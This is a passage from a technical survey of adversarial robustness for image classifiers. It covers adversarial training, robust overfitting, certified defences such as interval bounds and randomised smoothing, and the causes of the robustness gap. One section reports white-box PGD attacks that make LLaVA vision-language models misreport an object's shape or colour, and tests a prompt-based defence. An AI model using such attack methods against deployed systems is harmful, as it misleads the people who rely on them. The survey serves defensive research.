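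Weight averaging adds almost no computation to training. The developer keeps a running average of the weights and uses that average for the final model. At each step, Bartoldson and colleagues kept 99.5% of the old average and added 0.5% of the new weights.

TRADES accounts for only part of the nine-point gap between its result and Mądry and colleagues' on the same type of network. In You and Lee's controlled comparison, it added less than two points. Another model on RobustBench, trained with the plain loss and stopped at the right time, reached 53.42%, slightly above the TRADES model's 53.08%, but it used a wider network.

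### Newer architectures and other datasets

Changing the network's design has given smaller gains than adding data. In 2023, a redesigned WideResNet reached 71.07%, against 70.69% for the standard version. Wu and colleagues' smaller vision transformer, with 85 million parameters, reached 71.31% with the same synthetic images and number of passes. Their larger one reached 72.17%, and 74.97% (74.94% in one of their tables) after training five times as long, for 10,000 passes. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their WideResNet for about as long, so the larger transformer's 1.3-point lead over it is some evidence for the transformer design.

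The transformer also needed a different optimiser. Its clean accuracy reached only 75.06% with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets, but 94.35% with an optimiser called Lion. Switching a WideResNet to Lion changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the optimiser alone does not explain the transformer's lead.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) keeps the existing network and adds a module that strengthens some internal signals and weakens others. It reports a gain of 4.99 points against a combination of attacks for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. MeanSparse, which also altered internal signals, was less robust than its AutoAttack results suggested, so a module of this kind needs to be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it.

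The next table compares the leading models on RobustBench with Wu and colleagues' larger transformer. The L2 and ImageNet figures come from Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's ranking for that dataset.

| Dataset and budget | Leader: clean | Leader: robust | Transformer: clean | Transformer: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 95.76% | 74.97% |
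| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | – | – |

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has only 500 real examples. The best result on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%, from the same type of network and training that reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10.

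On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.52% on clean images and 0% under attack. In 2020, adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack to 34.96%. The current leader, at 59.68%, is a Swin-L, a large transformer that relates patches within small windows. These results aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the perturbation budget on ImageNet is half as large. Small differences in the ranking also mean little, because it uses only 5,000 test images. The top two models, at 59.68% and 59.56%, differ by six images.

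### Robust overfitting

Training for longer can make a network less robust. Its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, while its accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this effect, called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020).

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on ten-step PGD had 46.74% robust accuracy under the same attack at the best version saved during training, but only 39.90% at the last. Clean accuracy fell only from 83.71% to 83.21%, so a developer tracking only clean accuracy would have missed the problem. Robust accuracy fell by even more in a network trained with the MART loss, from 49.08% to 41.12%.

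Accuracy fell, but the size of the fall is less certain. Under Auto-PGD, the first network's accuracy fell only from 44.36% to 42.62%. The last version was more accurate under Auto-PGD than under ten-step PGD, which is unexpected because Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets some images aside, attacks them regularly during training and keeps the version of the network that classifies them best under attack. You and Lee, following Rice and colleagues, do this with ten-step PGD. The 2023 CIFAR-10 leader used 40 steps on 1,024 images from the training set. Choosing the version by its score on the test images would inflate the published result.

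Early stopping avoids the damage but does not let the network benefit from further training. More data can make longer training useful. With 50 million synthetic images, Wu and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 passes and used the last version. Another method, adversarial weight perturbation, disturbs both the weights and the images during training, so that small changes to either do little harm to the trained network. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained this way without extra data reached 56.17%, three points more than the TRADES model of the same size.

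### The collapse of one-step training

Replacing PGD with a one-step attack removes most of the extra computation, but the network can suddenly lose all its robustness, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, which develops gradually, this collapse can happen within a single pass through the data, as it did in Pan's experiment.

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM that had 90.3% accuracy on clean images and 95.1% under FGSM, but 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a clear sign of this failure. The failure does not show up in the training loss, because the one-step attack no longer finds inputs close to the worst case.

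Wong, Rice and Kolter made one-step training much more useful in *Fast is better than free* (2020) by starting the attack from a random point. Their network reached 43.21% on RobustBench, less than a point below Mądry and colleagues' larger one. You and Lee note that this method, FGSM-RS, is still prone to collapse. Later remedies include:

- N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before the step and does not clip the result to the budget.
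- FGSM-GA adds a penalty that keeps the gradient at the image similar to the gradient at a random point nearby.
- FGSM-PGI starts each attack from the perturbation it found for the same image in an earlier pass.

A developer can also attack held-out images with PGD after every pass and return to an earlier version if accuracy on them suddenly drops. The attack needs enough steps to reveal a collapse, because Pan's collapsed network looked robust under a three-step attack.

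### Cheaper training

You and Lee compared these methods on a ResNet-18, using one graphics card and early stopping. Robust accuracy is for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.64% | 0.00% | 0.57 |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 |
| FGSM-GA | 82.93% | 45.75% | 3.02 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48% | 48.41% | 0.89 |
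| PGD, 10 steps | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 82.11% | 50.16% | 3.50 |

FGSM-PGI matched PGD training in well under half the time, while the gradient penalty made FGSM-GA slower than PGD training. These times are only a rough guide. N-FGSM needs an extra forward and backward pass for each batch, so it should take noticeably longer than ordinary training unless the two runs differed in some other way.

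You and Lee's own proposal leaves the attack alone and changes the loss in the weight update. If z is the list of logits for the clean image and z′ the list for the attacked one, the new loss is:

QUB = L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

This quadratic upper bound is never lower than the loss on the attacked image. For the cat picture, the bound is 0.17 + 0.35 + 0.81 = 1.33, and the actual loss is 1.05. Minimising the bound rewards a correct answer on the clean image and penalises large changes in the logits, much as TRADES does.

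The bound raised robust accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 48.33% to 49.91% for PGD training. You and Lee say that it improved every method they combined it with except FGSM-RS, which fell from 43.34% to 38.48%. Under AutoAttack, however, the best one-step method did not improve, scoring 48.41% without the bound and 48.35% with it. The bound seems to help weaker methods catch up more than it raises the best accuracy that one-step training can reach.

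### Other norms and larger budgets

A network trained against one kind of perturbation can remain vulnerable to another, because the permitted regions overlap only partly. On CIFAR-10, the usual L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value 16 times as far as the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 does, while the L∞ budget allows a much greater total L2 length. Perfect robustness within the L∞ budget would therefore guarantee robustness only up to an L2 length of 0.031, and perfect robustness within the L2 budget would guarantee it only up to L∞ 2.3/255.

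Training against L∞ attacks also gives some robustness to L2 attacks. Rony and colleagues ran L2 attacks on the L∞-trained network from Mądry and colleagues. It kept 56.1% accuracy at an L2 bound of 0.5, 11.5 points less than a network trained against L2 attacks.

A developer can train a model against attacks under several norms at once. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) did so with an attack that tries a step under each of the L1, L2 and L∞ norms and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Training against several norms seems to lower accuracy on clean images. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) counted 8,174 correct answers on the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images for Maini, Wong and Kolter's network, and 8,706 for one of the same design trained only against L1 attacks. The two networks come from different papers, so other training choices may account for part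 of the gap.

Robustness can also end abruptly beyond the training budget. When the budget doubled, the accuracy of Durgule's Fashion-MNIST network fell to 8.35%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at L∞ 0.3, lost accuracy sharply at budgets slightly above that. Its first layer may explain this, because only three of its 32 filters were active and each compared single pixels with a threshold. A perturbation too small to push a dark pixel over the threshold had no effect, but a slightly larger one could push it over. When the team built such thresholds into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

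The MNIST network also seemed to resist L2 perturbations as large as 4.5. However, PGD could have missed successful perturbations, because a pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero.

Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy when images are changed in ways that fall outside any norm bound. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three trained against L∞ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training can help across a wider set of corruptions, such as blur and noise. The ordinary model's accuracy on these averaged 73.46%, while two WideResNet-70-16 models adversarially trained with extra data averaged 82.82% (L∞) and 88.23% (L2).

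### Extra computation at inference

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers is another possible defence. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, argue that this helps much more if the model has already had adversarial training. They tested three versions of LLaVA on 200 images carrying transfer attacks at 16/255. FARE has a lightly hardened image encoder, and Delta2 had adversarial training throughout. Each model chose from 30 possible labels, either directly or after writing out its reasoning:

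| Model | Clean: direct | Clean: reasoning | Attacked: direct | Attacked: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked images, only the gains for FARE and Delta2 were statistically significant at the 1% level. But the gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points are close together for a test of 200 images. For FARE and Delta2, reasoning helped about as much on clean images as on attacked ones, so it may have improved general recognition rather than resistance to attack. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points on attacked images in a harder test with 1,000 labels, and neither gain was significant.

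The team also ran white-box PGD attacks that tried to make the models misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, the prompt contained a correct description of the object and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the image. Repeating the description five times was a simple way to spend more computation. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded:

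| Model | Budget | No description | Repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the attack never succeeded against Delta2 within the 100-step limit. At the same bound, it took longer to succeed against FARE, whose encoder was trained at only 2/255, than against LLaVA, but at 64/255 it took only slightly longer.

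These results support the view that extra computation adds to adversarial training but cannot replace it. They are weaker evidence of a usable defence, because the prompt gave the model the right answer, which a real user would not have. An attacker can also run more than 63 steps. At 64/255, a quarter of the full brightness range, the successful attack on Delta2 had visibly turned a round football into something like a cube, so "cube" was no longer clearly a wrong answer.

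## Proving that no perturbation within the budget succeeds

The robust accuracy measured on an adversarially trained network depends on which attacks the testers tried, and those attacks can miss perturbations that would succeed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a handwritten 8 with 200 steps of PGD and ten restarts at an L∞ budget of 0.1, and the network still classified it as an 8. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

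A proof that covers every permitted perturbation guarantees that no attack within the budget can change that model's answer for that image. It does not cover larger budgets, or changes that exceed the budget, such as a small rotation. It also does not show that the answer is correct.

A certificate can be useful even when nobody knows the correct label. If the model gives the same answer for every image within ε of the one it receives, and an attacker changed the original by at most ε, then the model would have given that answer for the original too.

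### Pushing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, and calculates the range that each neuron can then take. For a layer with weights W and constants b, it tracks the centre m and half-width r of each range:

m′ = Wm + b, r′ = |W|r

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to both ends of a range gives the new range. The image is certified if the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class. The calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

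A network with two neurons per layer receives inputs of 0.6 and 0.4, and the budget is 0.1. The first neuron adds the two inputs, the second subtracts the second input from the first, and both apply a ReLU. The inputs range from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.3 to 0.5, so the first neuron ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from 0 to 0.4. The network answers "cat" if the two neurons add up to more than 0.9. Adding their intervals gives a range of 0.8 to 1.6, which includes values below 0.9, so the intervals cannot certify the image.

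In fact, no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. The sum is always twice the first input, so it lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The intervals are too wide because they include the case where both neurons are at their minimum, which can't happen, since the first reaches its minimum when the second input is low and the second when it is high. At half the budget, the intervals give 1.0 to 1.4 and the proof succeeds.

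Stacking more copies of the same layer makes the problem worse. These are the ranges of the first neuron in each layer:

| Layer | True range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 1.2 to 4.0 |

By the fourth layer, the bound is 3.5 times as wide as the true range.

Methods such as CROWN track how each neuron depends on the inputs. Where a ReLU might be on or off, they enclose it between two straight lines. In the example, CROWN would find that the sum is twice the first input and certify the image. However, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that training with such linear bounds can take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training.

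Loose intervals work well if the network is trained with them. Gowal and colleagues compute the loss with the correct logit at its lowest possible value and every other logit at its highest. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. They start with a budget of zero and raise it slowly, because the intervals are too wide at first for stable training. Training then produces weights that keep the intervals narrow. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of images, and an exact solver, which needs far more computation, certified 32.04%.

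A network trained with interval bounds can be hard to certify with other methods. For one such network, Zhang and colleagues certified 26.66% of test images with interval bounds but only 17.32% with CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a poor match between the network and the proof method.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier either proves that no successful perturbation exists or finds one. Each ReLU computes one linear function when it is on and another when it is off, so the verifier can split the problem into cases that are easy to solve. The number of cases makes this difficult, since 20 undecided ReLUs give up to about a million combinations.

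*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an early solver of this kind and tested it on the small networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Current solvers use linear bounds to rule out many cases at once, but they still work poorly on networks that were not trained for verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a test in which one such solver had 1,000 seconds for each of ten images on a seven-layer, adversarially trained network and verified none of them.

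Verification is slow even for networks trained to be verified. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) spent 1,311 hours verifying the candidate networks from one training method on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks came out best.

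### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size or design because it doesn't require analysing their layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classify each copy and take the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote and not to the underlying network, which they train on noisy images so that it can recognise them.

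If the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and no other class gets more than p_B, the vote cannot change within an L2 radius of:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal variable falls with probability p. The simplest bound on the other classes is p_B = 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of at least 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

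The proof considers the worst possible network. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that the network classified at least 90% of the original cloud correctly. Among networks that meet this condition, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. In the example, this boundary is 0.64 from the image. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards it, the correct class keeps 75% of the votes. At 0.64 the vote is tied, and any real network that meets the condition does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible without knowing more about the network than its vote shares.

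Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit on its true vote share with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The certificate for each image has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also caps the certified radius at about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, so a model with noise σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1.

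### Removing the noise before the vote

Training a network on very noisy images lowers its accuracy. Denoised smoothing instead uses a separate model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image, then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The certificate still holds because the proof applies to the denoiser and classifier together as one network.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser. Unlike DiffPure, their defence provides a certificate for each image and removes all the noise in a single step. Repeated denoising makes images sharper but tends to add details that belong to another class.

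The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet at four L2 budgets. PixelDP was the first smoothing defence with a certificate for ImageNet. The third row shows the best result at each budget among several models trained specially for smoothing.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 16% | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best specially trained models by 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
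| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues say they beat the specially trained models at budgets up to 2, but their figures support this only up to 1.0. Each figure is also the best of three noise levels, so no single model achieves all of them. Their model with noise of 0.25 certifies 71.1% at a budget of 0.5 and nothing at 1.0. The model with noise of 1.0 certifies 13.1% at a budget of 3.0, but its clean accuracy is only 60.0%, compared with 82.8% for the model with noise of 0.25.

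On CIFAR-10, denoised smoothing with a fine-tuned classifier raised certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 from Cohen and colleagues' 43% to 65.5%. Newer methods have not clearly improved on denoised smoothing. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports beating every baseline it tested, with certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, but denoised smoothing had reached 48.7% and 38.1% at those budgets in 2022. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that diffusion-based methods still led on ImageNet, though its own method ran 9 to 12 times faster.

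### The dimension penalty under L∞

A smoothing certificate is much weaker when converted to the L∞ norm. For an image with d input values, an L2 radius of R guarantees only R/√d in L∞, because an L∞ perturbation can change every value by the full bound. A radius of 0.64 covers about 3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 input values, and about 0.4/255 on an ImageNet image with 150,528.

The L2 radius would have to be about 6.1 to cover the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. With 100,000 samples, certifying that radius would take noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.6, which is more than the full range from black to white.

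Changing the type of noise would not stop the certified L∞ radius from shrinking as the input dimension d grows. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest radius that can be certified shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that the noise needed to certify a fixed L∞ radius must grow with d until it overwhelms the information in the image.

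These results have two limits. First, Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture can tolerate more noise. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 16 times as many pixels as one of 56 by 56, but averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, which cancels the fourfold increase in √d. Second, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves its version of the penalty only for certificates that rely solely on the probability of a correct answer under noise. A certificate that used more information might do better, but *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes an earlier attempt that improved the certificates only a little.

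### Networks that limit their own sensitivity

Another approach is to build a network with a known limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes, called a Lipschitz constant. If the correct class's score leads by 2 and the lead can change by at most 4 per unit of L2 distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that a model with a known constant can certify an image in one forward pass. Multiplying the constants of an ordinary network's layers usually gives a bound that is far too high, so designers use special layers that keep it low.

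*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) certified 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 budget of 108/255 (about 0.42). Denoised smoothing certifies a larger share even at a budget of 0.5, but it needs thousands of forward passes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at an L2 budget of 1.

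### Certified accuracy beside attacked accuracy

Interval methods certify L∞ budgets directly. RobustBench lists both a proof and an attack result for one model by Zhang and colleagues. The table compares that model with two networks that Melis and colleagues trained for certification, and with the adversarially trained teachers whose outputs those networks learned to imitate. All results are for CIFAR-10, and the attack results come from AutoAttack.

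| Model | L∞ budget | Clean | Attacked | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Their teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Their teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |

The proof and the attack together narrow the first model's true robust accuracy to a range 0.4 percentage points wide, but the model misclassifies more than half of all unperturbed images. The teachers scored zero because the verifier ran out of time on a sample of ten images, so their scores don't show that successful perturbations exist.

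The highest certified accuracy at a budget of 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench has an accuracy of 73.71% under attack at the same budget. The gap is smaller at an L2 budget of 0.5, where denoised smoothing reaches a certified accuracy of 65.5% and Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 86.06% under attack.

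Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Plain interval training, which dates from 2018, reaches 35.28% with careful tuning, and Melis and colleagues reach 35.84%. That difference is within the margin of error for 10,000 images, although clean accuracy rose by five points. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that newer methods lose much of their claimed advantage when researchers tune the older ones properly. Kaulen and colleagues confirmed that progress has stalled at large budgets, but found real improvements at 2/255. They also showed that the common practice of tuning on the test images inflates published results.

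### When to choose a certificate

A certificate is worthwhile when one missed perturbation would be serious, the budget is small, and the developer can choose the model with certification in mind. It is also useful when gradient masking makes attack results hard to trust. For a large L∞ budget on an existing network, accuracy under a strong adaptive attack is more informative, because most proof methods will certify almost no inputs.

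| Method | Best suited to | Cost per certified image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | L∞, networks trained for it | About two forward passes | Certain |
| Lipschitz network | L2 | One forward pass | Certain |
| Randomised smoothing | L2, any network | 10,000 to 100,000 passes | 99.9% confidence |
| Exact verifier | Small networks | Up to 1,000 seconds or more | Certain, if it finishes |

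Carlini and colleagues report a speed of 825 copies per second for CIFAR-10 on an A100 graphics card. At that speed, 100,000 copies for one image take about two minutes, and certifying all 10,000 test images would take two weeks on one card.

A service that needs only the smoothed answer, without a radius for each input, can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet picture with 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, but the model abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the service abstain often by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied, even when the perturbation is too small to change the true majority.

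## Judging what limits robust accuracy

Even Wu and colleagues' transformer, the best CIFAR-10 model so far, is 21 percentage points less accurate under attack at an L∞ budget of 8/255 than on clean images. Researchers have attributed this gap to too little training data, fragile patterns in the images, a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, high-dimensional geometry, and the way networks store information. Several of these explanations can be true at once, so it is useful to ask how much of the gap each one accounts for.

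### Too few training images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their model, each example has d inputs and belongs to one of two classes. Each input averages about +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with the class that gets +1 varying by input, and normally distributed noise hides most of the difference.

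Suppose there are 3,072 inputs and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7. A learner uses the values of one example from the first class as the weights of a linear classifier. For new examples, the score in favour of the correct class averages 3,072 and typically varies by about 800, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights consist mostly of noise. An attacker who can change every input by 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 4,700, which makes the answer wrong. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels out. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 1,900, so the classifier is usually still right.

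Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in their model, the number of examples every learning method needs for robustness grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d, even where one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. But the result depends on the type of data. If each input coordinate can take only two values, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value needs no more examples for robustness than for accuracy. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned thresholds of this kind.

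Results on CIFAR-10 fit the data explanation well. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified almost all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. Adding images has since raised robust accuracy more than any other change. But Bartoldson and colleagues' model reached only 73.71% robust accuracy with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Synthetic images may be less varied than new photographs, so this result does not show that real data would stop helping at the same point.

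### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are fragile because they rely on faint patterns that really do predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They called these patterns non-robust features. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Choose a wrong class for each training image.
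2. Use a targeted attack to make an ordinary network assign the image to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class, so that to a person the whole dataset looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of test images correctly when the wrong training labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when every class always received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is the stronger evidence because, if every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify dogs in the test set as frogs too. The network can classify dogs correctly only by learning from the perturbations.

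Replying in *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features, which explained at least 23.5 of 88 points of accuracy in a test with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the version of the test with fixed labels rules out this explanation, because its robust features point to the wrong class.

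*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others still gave the correct answer. They fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8%, whereas ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the new one 52.1% of the time. When the relabelling experiment was repeated with these perturbations, accuracy on the correct labels was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing useful about the classes. Even with PGD, the network trained in the relabelling experiment gave the shifted label to 40.4% of test images, so under this L∞ budget it had learned more from the visible objects than from the faint patterns.

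Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise without any fragile patterns in the data. The task was to tell black images from white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. After it had been trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, it changed its answer on nearly all test images when they were perturbed by 0.01, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such flaws exist, but said they had claimed only that removing them will not be enough while networks also learn fragile but useful patterns.

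The usefulness of these patterns is less clear. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built versions of Tiny-ImageNet that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. With ordinary supervised training, networks trained on the non-robust version reached 65% of the accuracy of those trained on natural images. With contrastive learning, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, they reached only 7%, compared with 78% for the robust version. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. They also found that networks trained on the robust version had limited robustness under AutoAttack, which weakens the claim that cleaning the data is enough to make a network robust. None of these experiments measures how much of the 21-point gap comes from non-robust features.

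### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues argued that on some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In a small example of such data, one strong input equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak inputs each average 0.03 times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. The average of the weak inputs has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses it is more accurate than one that uses the strong input.

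An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift all the weak inputs so that they look exactly as they would for the other class, while the strong input hardly moves. Suppose the strong input is near +1 and the weak inputs point to −1. On clean data, this nearly always means the strong input is wrong and the label is −1, but under attack it usually means the label is +1. The classifier must give the same answer in both cases, and if it follows the strong input, it loses almost five percentage points of clean accuracy.

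The main objection to this trade-off is that it arises only when the budget is large enough to make one class look like the other, and real classes are further apart than that. If any two images from different classes differ by more than twice the budget in at least one pixel, a perturbed image is always closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. At a budget of 8/255, the required difference is just over 16 brightness steps, and two photographs of different objects almost always differ by more than that in at least one pixel. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe data for which such a classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile. On this view, the lost accuracy reflects how we train networks and how much data we have, rather than an unavoidable limit.

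*VanillaBench* measured the loss for 186 defended models from RobustBench. The table gives the average fall in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture and with the best ordinary model of any kind:

| Test | Models with an exact match | Loss against the same architecture | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
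| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The last column covers all 186 models and mixes the accuracy lost by making a model robust with the accuracy lost by choosing a weaker architecture. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, although the ordinary models' scores come from other projects with their own training recipes. Many of the defended models also had extra training data, so robustness may reduce accuracy by more than this comparison shows.

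These averages include many older models. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had clean accuracy averaging 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, half the difference for the full set. Clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together since 2018, which would be hard to explain if a fixed trade-off caused most of the gap. A developer working with a given network and dataset still has to give up some clean accuracy to gain robustness.

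### Limits from geometry and computation

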